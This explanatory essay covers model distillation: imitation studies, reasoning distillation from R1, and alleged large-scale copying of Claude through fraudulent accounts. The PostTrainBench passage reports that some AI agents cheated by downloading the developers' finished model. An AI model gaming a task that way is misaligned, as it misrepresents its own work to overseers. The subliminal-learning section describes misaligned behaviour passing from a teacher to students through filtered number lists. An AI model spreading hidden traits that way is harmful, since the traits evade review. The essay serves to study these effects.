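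If the training text contains only the word "water", ordinary training scores each student by −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, and cannot tell them apart. The divergence can. For Student A it is 0, and for Student B it is

$$0.25\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05}+0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx 0.40-0.08=0.32$$

Training on the divergence would therefore raise Student B's probability for "food" and lower its probability for "coffee", without anyone having to write down that "food" is the better second choice.

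Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean made this method well known in 2015. They noted that a good image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and that these small probabilities show how the classifier generalises. In one experiment they distilled a network that read handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

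### Learning from text alone

Companies that sell access to a model usually provide its text and not its full probabilities. The student then trains on the words the teacher happened to choose. Each choice carries less information, but the choices add up. When the teacher writes "food", which it does a quarter of the time, Student B's penalty exceeds Student A's by ln 5, or about 1.61. When the teacher writes "coffee", Student A's penalty is larger by the same amount. On average, Student B does worse by

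$$0.25\times 1.61-0.05\times 1.61\approx 0.32$$

which is the divergence again. So with enough text the student receives the same lesson as it would from the probabilities. In practice a long passage rarely occurs twice, and the student has to learn from similar passages instead.

A student model trained on text can therefore learn regularities that nobody has noticed, as long as they appear in the text often enough. Experiments are needed to measure how much real ability it gains this way, and the early results were discouraging.

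### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that their models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

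In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the student models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the student models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, one model wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases in which ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81 per cent, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, a student gave a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

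Narrower training worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions, then trained the same models on them.

| Training | Score of the 7-billion-weight model | Score of the 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

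ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow training closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and almost two-thirds for the larger one. Starting with a larger model also helped much more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that modest later training mainly draws out abilities it already has.

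The result shows how easily an observer can mistake a copy of a model's style for a copy of its ability. But the student models were trained mostly on finished answers, which left out much of the work the teacher model did to produce them.

### Worked reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's outputs, roughly three-quarters of which were worked reasoning, to train six smaller models based on its competitors' open models. The results were far better than those of 2023. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, one of the six models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent, close to R1's 79.8.

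As an alternative, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight model by having it attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding correct answers, which is how R1 had acquired much of its own skill. After more than 10,000 rounds of this training, the model scored 47 per cent. R1's written reasoning evidently contained something that the smaller model had not learned from practice, although more practice might have narrowed the gap.

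The s1 study, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published a few weeks later, needed much less. They chose 1,000 difficult questions, collected worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained another 32-billion-weight model on it for 26 minutes. Its score on the same 30 competition problems rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected, instead of the best 1,000, raised the score only from 15 to 16.

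A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so the student model must have acquired most of its mathematical ability in its original training. The examples taught it to try an approach, check the result and start again. This supports the view of Gudibande and colleagues that ability comes mainly from the original training, even though the gains were much larger than theirs. Their students started from weaker models and had fewer examples of how to work through a problem.

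R1's outputs passed on a way of working to student models that had the background to use it. Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on how the term is defined. R1's reasoning is explicit in the sense that it is written out as text. But nobody had written instructions for when to abandon a line of reasoning, and the student models learned this from many examples.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A student may still have learned only to handle problems like those in its training set. Several papers from 2026 test this, and the results depend heavily on what the student imitates.

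Polished solutions can be poor teaching material. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained directly to imitate experts' solutions scored highest on the training problems but did worse on test problems. Experts writing for readers skip steps and make answers seem obvious, and the models copied these shortcuts. A method that discouraged the shortcuts lowered training scores but improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. Readers of the TEA laser papers had a similar difficulty.

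*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that student models trained on both right and wrong attempts at reasoning did better outside the subject they had trained on than those trained only on right ones. For models trained on mathematics, the tests included planning and medicine.

A student model can sometimes outperform the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), the researchers used abstract symbols to teach students basic forms of inference, such as deduction, and then tested them on realistic problems. In one comparison, 13 of 16 students beat a teacher that scored about 77, and the best reached almost 82. Students learned better from a teacher in their own model family on the realistic problems, but on symbolic problems the stronger teacher was better regardless of family.

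Claims that a distilled model can handle unfamiliar tasks depend on how unfamiliar those tasks are. *Probing to Refine* (2026) tested distilled students on four sets of questions that they had not trained on, and its method beat a rival by an average of 4.9 points with one student model and 3.3 with another. But one set consisted of school mathematics problems turned backwards, and the student had trained on the ordinary version. Success on that set is evidence against simple memorising, though a person who could solve the ordinary problems would expect to manage the reversed ones too.

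These results make the 2023 conclusion look too pessimistic as a general rule. Student models can gain abilities that carry over to related tasks, particularly when the training data shows how a problem was solved and the student already contains a good deal of knowledge. None of the experiments shows a student matching all of its teacher's abilities.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In all these cases, a person reading the training text could see what the student was supposed to learn. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. Before training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the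 time, and afterwards it did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

One teacher model had also become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Some students trained on numbers it generated gave malicious answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later experiments that also found misaligned behaviour passing from teacher to student.

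The effect was strong when both models came from the same starting model and mostly disappeared when they did not. A little geometry helps to explain why. Suppose that making the teacher love owls shifts the original weights by a small amount *d*, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's weights by *δ*. If both began with the same weights, the squared distance between them changes by

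$$\|\delta\|^2-2\,\delta\cdot d$$

where *δ · d* is positive if the two shifts point partly in the same direction. For a small enough shift the first term is negligible, and the student ends up closer to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument for models that also process images.

The shifts tend to agree because the student is correcting its differences from the teacher. In a model with a single weighted sum, like the one that sorted pictures of four squares, the two outputs for an input *x* differ by *d · x*. Correcting this shifts the student by *η*(*d · x*)*x*, where *η* is a small positive number, so that

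$$\delta\cdot d=\eta\,(d\cdot x)^2\ge 0$$

whatever *x* is. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for one small step in more complicated networks. The proof needs the shared start because a given weight can do quite different work in two networks that began differently. It also says nothing about how strongly a particular trait will appear after thousands of steps.

That strength varies a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a common way of training a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each large table of them. For a table of 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest possible correction (rank 1) has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the table. Nief and colleagues found the effect strongest at intermediate ranks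 and absent when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disagree about the cause. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all free to change. Other restraints on training, such as a penalty for large changes, also strengthened the effect, as did a larger number of different examples, so it is hard to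 dismiss the effect as a peculiarity of LoRA.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that some traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing lists of numbers. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often detect the teacher's preference by reading such answers. In those cases, the student may just be picking up faint hints in the text.

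### Shared background in people and models

Human learners need a shared background too. Checkhov could teach the Glasgow group to hang a sapphire crystal in two short visits because its members were already experimental physicists. He may also have passed on habits that neither side noticed. Subliminal learning looks like an extreme case of this, since no reader could detect the teacher model's preference for owls in the numbers it generated.

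But the physicists in Moscow and Glasgow shared an understanding of their subject, though they had trained separately and in different languages. Two language models can know the same physics and still fail to pass a trait through lists of numbers, because that depends on their weights having started out the same. No two people start out that alike, not even identical twins. A learner who watches someone grease a thread also sees the relevant action, whereas the lists of numbers contain nothing about owls.

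Most of these experiments also transferred a preference, which is much simpler than a skill. The closest any came to transferring a skill was a small image experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The student network learned only to match some extra outputs of a digit-reading network on pictures of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. It then identified more than half of the digits in a test, where guessing would have got about a tenth. This worked only when both networks started with the same weights, and the student received exact numerical outputs, so the result is not evidence that a company could extract a rival's programming ability from unrelated text.

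### What the outputs leave out

Even relevant outputs are an incomplete record of how the teacher works. Many companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites protection against copying as a reason for summarizing the reasoning of its model Claude. A student trained on the visible answers may then be in the same position as the ChatGPT imitators of 2023.

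Hiding a model's reasoning only partly prevents another model from learning from it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes how a student model can learn from a stronger teacher's actions alone. The student uses the actions as hints while it practises, and works out its own reasoning. This beat a standard method that had access to the teacher's reasoning, and with two student models the gains carried over to search tasks outside the training domain. The teacher's reasoning mattered more for smaller models, presumably because they were less able to reconstruct it.

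Selecting which outputs to train on removes more information. DeepSeek kept only R1's correct solutions when it assembled the reasoning examples for its student models. The examples included successful attempts in which R1 revised its reasoning along the way, but no failed attempts. The buyer of a jet engine likewise sees only the turbine blades that passed inspection and cannot order a bad casting. A model's owner, however, can give it the same question a hundred times and collect the failures.

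Developers can also have the student model try a task and the teacher model mark the result. The student then gets corrections to its own mistakes, which a collection of the teacher's best work may never cover. This is closer than imitation to apprenticeship and to what Checkhov did when he adjusted the apparatus in Glasgow.

Questioning the teacher model, however extensively, will not reveal how its developers trained it. Its outputs don't include the original training text, the developers' choices in preparing that text, or the experiments they abandoned. A student model can perform about as well without its own developers learning any of this, much as a laboratory could buy a TEA laser without learning to build one.

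### The accusations of copying

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model would have included some AI-written text.

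Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave much higher counts in September.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count (2026) |
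|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to TechSpot. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

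In a joint report summarised by Caixin (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

The accused companies and the Chinese government reject the accusations or have not answered them. Moonshot's reply concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, as saying that K3 improved because of original changes to its design and was not a distilled copy. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised the model's release but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

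Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's model Fable in developing K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. If those dates are right, Moonshot couldn't have built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but it could still have used them in a last round of training, since such training took only 26 minutes for the s1 model.

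China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the state-owned Global Times covered the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Independent researchers also complained of a lack of evidence in the case of K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

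Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from account and technical data, which outsiders cannot inspect. It also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Still, it describes specific accounts, and pointing out that distillation is common does not address them.

Just Security may be right to conclude that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", but evidence of copying, such as a count of exchanges, doesn't establish how much the copying helped. The s1 study got large gains from 1,000 examples, while the conversations in the 2023 study produced almost none. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, and that several companies had Claude grade answers or clean up data. The experiments are less consistent with the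 claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, because a student's success in them depended heavily on the model it started from.

Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model's improved reasoning helps even in subjects that barely appear in the copied exchanges, including dangerous ones in biology and computer security. This claim goes further than the published studies, though it fits the better results on unfamiliar tasks, and Anthropic has not given figures for it. The company says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student, but Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's answers became less toxic and learned to decline some requests. Both can be true, because a student can copy refusals only if they are in its training examples, and it cannot copy a separate filter that blocks a request before the model answers.

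American companies disagree about the remedy. In July 2026 the head of Nvidia published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging governments not to confuse an ordinary training method with taking data without permission. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that the accusers had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

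## Having a model's weights and being able to build the next model

A company that distils a rival's model ends up with a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. Anyone who gets hold of the rival's weights has the original itself. If a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is

$$70\times10^{9}\times2\ \text{bytes}=140\ \text{gigabytes}$$

The weights file fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 19 minutes. Every copy works exactly like the original. Someone with the file can have as many working models as there are computers to run them, whereas someone who captures a jet engine has only one and must learn a whole manufacturing process to make a second.

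### What the holder of the weights can do

Besides the weights, the holder needs a fairly short program for combining them and the list of tokens the model uses. Developers of open models publish both. Running the 70-billion-weight model takes two of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres, with little memory to spare. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one chip, usually with a small loss of quality. Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so even a free model can need very expensive hardware.

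Someone who has a model's weights can also train the model further, which took the s1 researchers 26 minutes, or study it by altering some weights and observing how its answers change. None of this requires knowing how the developers made the model.

Building the next model does require that knowledge, and the file contains little of it. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly, often hundreds of thousands of times. If *w*₀ stands for the starting values and *Δ* for each change, the file holds

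$$w_{\text{final}}=w_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_n$$

but only the total, much as a bank balance leaves out the individual payments. The holder cannot read from it the order of the training stages, or the failed runs that came before. People can sometimes get a model to repeat passages of its training text, but this recovers scraps of the collection. The developers' reasons for their choices were never in the numbers at all.

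*PostTrainBench* (2026) comes close to measuring the effect of having a model's weights without its developer's know-how. The researchers gave AI agents the weights of small "base" models, which had been trained on text but had not had the later training that makes a model a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on one chip to do that later training itself. The best agent's models scored 23.2 per cent, while the versions tuned by the original developers scored 51.1 per cent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, scored 4.5 per cent on the same tests with no further training.

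The developers had far more than ten hours and one chip, so the gap reflects resources as well as know-how. The agents could also beat the developers on a narrow target. One got a Gemma model to score 89 per cent on a test of using other software, where Google's own version scored 67 per cent. Some agents cheated by downloading the developers' finished version, which gave them the benefit of the skill they lacked.

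### Releasing everything

Most "open" models come with weights and a technical report, but not the training text. Since 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has also published the training text, code and logs for its OLMo models, along with hundreds of copies of the weights saved during training. These copies record some of the intermediate stages that can't be recovered from the final weights. An outsider can use them to find out when a model gained some ability, or to restart training partway through with different text.

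The institute trained its first 7-billion-weight model twice, at two computing centres with chips from different manufacturers, and the two versions scored almost the same. This is good evidence that the code and data are enough to reproduce the model, although the same team ran both attempts. It is weaker evidence that they are enough to build a better one, because settings that work at one size may fail at ten times that size.

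Meta built OPT-175B to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The summary sheet in *OPT* (2022) describes the training method in one line, which names AdamW, a standard procedure for adjusting weights. Meta also released the team's logbook, more than 100 pages of daily notes. Over two months of training on nearly 1,000 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Several times the model's error rose sharply instead of falling, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, made the training steps smaller and tried again. At one point they replaced AdamW with a simpler procedure, saw progress stall and switched back.

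Meta mentions these troubles briefly in its paper, which is more than most papers did. The logbook also records the order of events and what the engineers were thinking at the time, so this knowledge could be put into words. But a reader whose own run goes wrong in a slightly different way still has to decide whether the same remedy applies.

### Rebuilding research from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could replicate published research. For each of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, agents had to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments. They could search the web but could not look at the original code. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide the work into small requirements, 8,316 in total. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether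 it gave the published result. A language model marks each requirement as pass or fail, and the score is the weighted share of passes, so an agent can earn a fair score without reproducing any result.

The researchers also had people who had, or were studying for, machine-learning doctorates attempt a few of the papers. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison slightly favours the people, because it counts only the best of their three attempts at each paper. They could also use ChatGPT.

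Later systems do better by organising the work. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AiScientist, in which specialised agents share project files. In *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a strong model turns each paper into a detailed specification before cheaper models write the code.

| Who made the attempt | All 20 papers | The three papers in the human comparison |
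|---|---|---|
| People, best attempts | – | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 21.0% | – |
| o1, made to keep working (2025) | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (2026) | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| CLEAR (2026) | 29.9% | – |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 (2026) | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The 2026 attempts had a different grader, so small differences mean little. They also used models at least a generation older than the best of late 2026. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) was a harder and broader test, which gave ten frontier agents 93 tasks in 12 areas of research. The best agent earned 59 per cent of the partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but did worst at checking whether the results were valid.

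Agents have less trouble writing code that looks right. On a version of PaperBench that marks the code without running it, o1 scored 43.4 per cent, while the systems in *DeepCode* (2025) and *ReproAgent* (2026) scored 73.5 and 73.7 per cent. Agents struggle more when a program runs for hours and gives the wrong number. Chen and colleagues point out that the cause may be the data, the settings, the machine, a misreading of the paper or some combination of these.

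The missing two-thirds of AiScientist's score is not a measure of tacit knowledge. The original authors' code would not get full marks either, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. On the other hand, the agents had more than the paper to work from, because the authors had written clarifications for the test.

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Collins's three terms to sort the details that papers omit by where an agent can find them. They call a detail relational if it is in the code of earlier papers that the paper cites, somatic if the agent has to run its own program and see what goes wrong, and collective if the agent has to compare many related projects to learn the habits of the field. On 40 recent papers, their agent's programs performed on average within about 10 per cent of the official ones.

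Two of these categories bear little resemblance to Collins's. Debugging a program is not a bodily skill, and if an agent can extract a habit from public code, somebody has already written it down. Most of these details are relational in Collins's original sense, which may be why software can recover so many of them.

Better records should therefore help, and some evidence suggests that they do. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes research records designed for AI agents to read. Agents using them did better than the comparison agents on 8 of 15 papers, worse on 2 and equally well on 5. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11 per cent of the time, though a test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives about 3 per cent.

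### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper about its training in January 2025, but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Its first step was to repeat DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models. By May it had collected 350,000 worked solutions from R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's own. Because the solutions came from R1 itself, this result isn't evidence that outsiders could have made R1.

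In a project called DAPO, a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University led by Qiying Yu took on the harder task of reproducing DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 47 per cent on the same competition. When Yu's group followed the published method, their model scored 30 per cent. They suspected that the paper had left out important details. After finding several remedies of their own, they reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

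The most valuable remedy is easy to explain. In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times. Each answer gets a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its influence on the weights is proportional to

$$r-\bar r$$

where *r̄* is the average reward for that question. If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, it wastes more and more of its practice this way. Yu's group had the program skip such questions and draw new ones, which raised the score from 42 to 50.

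### Short secrets and experienced staff

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the laboratories' know-how similarly, speaking of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial spies, and a company has an interest in presenting its secrets as valuable. But the DAPO result supports his claim, since a rule that fits in one sentence added eight points.

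Yet somebody had to watch a training run stall and work out why before anyone could give Yu's group that sentence. Once people know such a trick, it is explicit knowledge that a spy can take, but the ability to find the next one is harder to steal. A thief with all of a laboratory's code might also struggle to tell which lines mattered, and some would fix problems that a new model will not have.

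Staff moves are the usual evidence that know-how lies in people. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. He told the CFR audience that they had a first version of their model Claude before ChatGPT came out, so it took them less than two years. Mistral, a French company founded in April 2023 by former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, took about five months to release a small model that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size.

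These cases show that a small, experienced group can start again quickly, but not whether its members brought good judgement or just remembered a few lines of code. Pay doesn't settle the question either, since the packages worth more than $100 million that Meta reportedly offered some researchers in 2025 would be a sensible price for a rare skill or for one of Amodei's secrets. But Meta hired dozens of people, and it would have needed fewer if it had wanted only a list of tricks.

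DeepSeek is a strong counterexample to the idea that only staff from the leading laboratories can pass on the skill. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and kept its reasoning and training method hidden. DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

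Part of that speed came from knowing that the approach worked. DeepSeek also had a strong base model, and in February 2024, months before o1 appeared, it had published the reward method it later used for R1. So the skill took longer than 130 days to build. Still, a capable team evidently did not need in-person help from anyone at OpenAI.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Most of the leading open models are now Chinese, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. That forecast rests largely on a chip shortage and a crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not mean that Chinese engineers had become less skilled.

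### Missing chips

Training needs an enormous amount of computing even when the staff know exactly what to do. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six for every weight and every token of training text. With *N* weights, *D* tokens and *n* chips that each do *f* useful calculations a second, the time is

$$t=\frac{6ND}{nf}$$

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500 years on one chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second, or three months on 2,000 such chips. Two chips are enough to run the finished model but too few to train another like it.

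Reporting from November 2026 helps to roughly separate the effect of chips from that of know-how. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the company, that it expects a gap of a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power, which a new American rule restricts. Moonshot's staff would know as much as before, so the extra delay would be due to chips. This is a forecast, not a measured delay.

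Moonshot's earlier success is also unclear evidence that skill can make up for a lack of chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

The causes of delay are harder to separate at Z.AI, another Chinese developer. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. On 23 November the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI's engineers have made up for some of their missing computing power through better design.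 Distillation can also make up for a lack of computing power, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that it could make the chip restrictions less effective.

Chips also affect how much engineers can learn. Yu's group found its remedies by training models and seeing what went wrong. A team that has enough chips for one run a month will make such discoveries more slowly than a team that has enough for ten, and after a few years outsiders may mistake the first team's shortage of chips for a shortage of talent.

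### AI systems that do the research

If a model can do AI research, its weights contain some of the skill needed to build the next model, and anyone who has the weights can copy that skill without understanding it. People don't have to steal a model to use this skill, because companies sell access to their models.

It is unclear how much of the skill current models have, but it is growing. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that none of its three new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as roughly the help of a good mid-career research engineer. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. A model at an intern's level could take over a lot of work and still be unable to run the laboratory.

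AI systems can also gain experience of a particular project through trial and error. On one competition task, Chen and colleagues' AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without human help. Its score rose from 0.903 to 0.982, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect result gets 1. Much of its success depended on shared files in which its agents recorded their plans, failures and diagnoses. Without these files, its score on PaperBench fell by 6.4 points.

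If a laboratory gave an AI research system years of the laboratory's logs, the system would have much of what papers leave out, including the failed runs. Someone who had copied only the weights would have the same system without the logs, so they would have to repeat many of those runs and would need the chips to do it.
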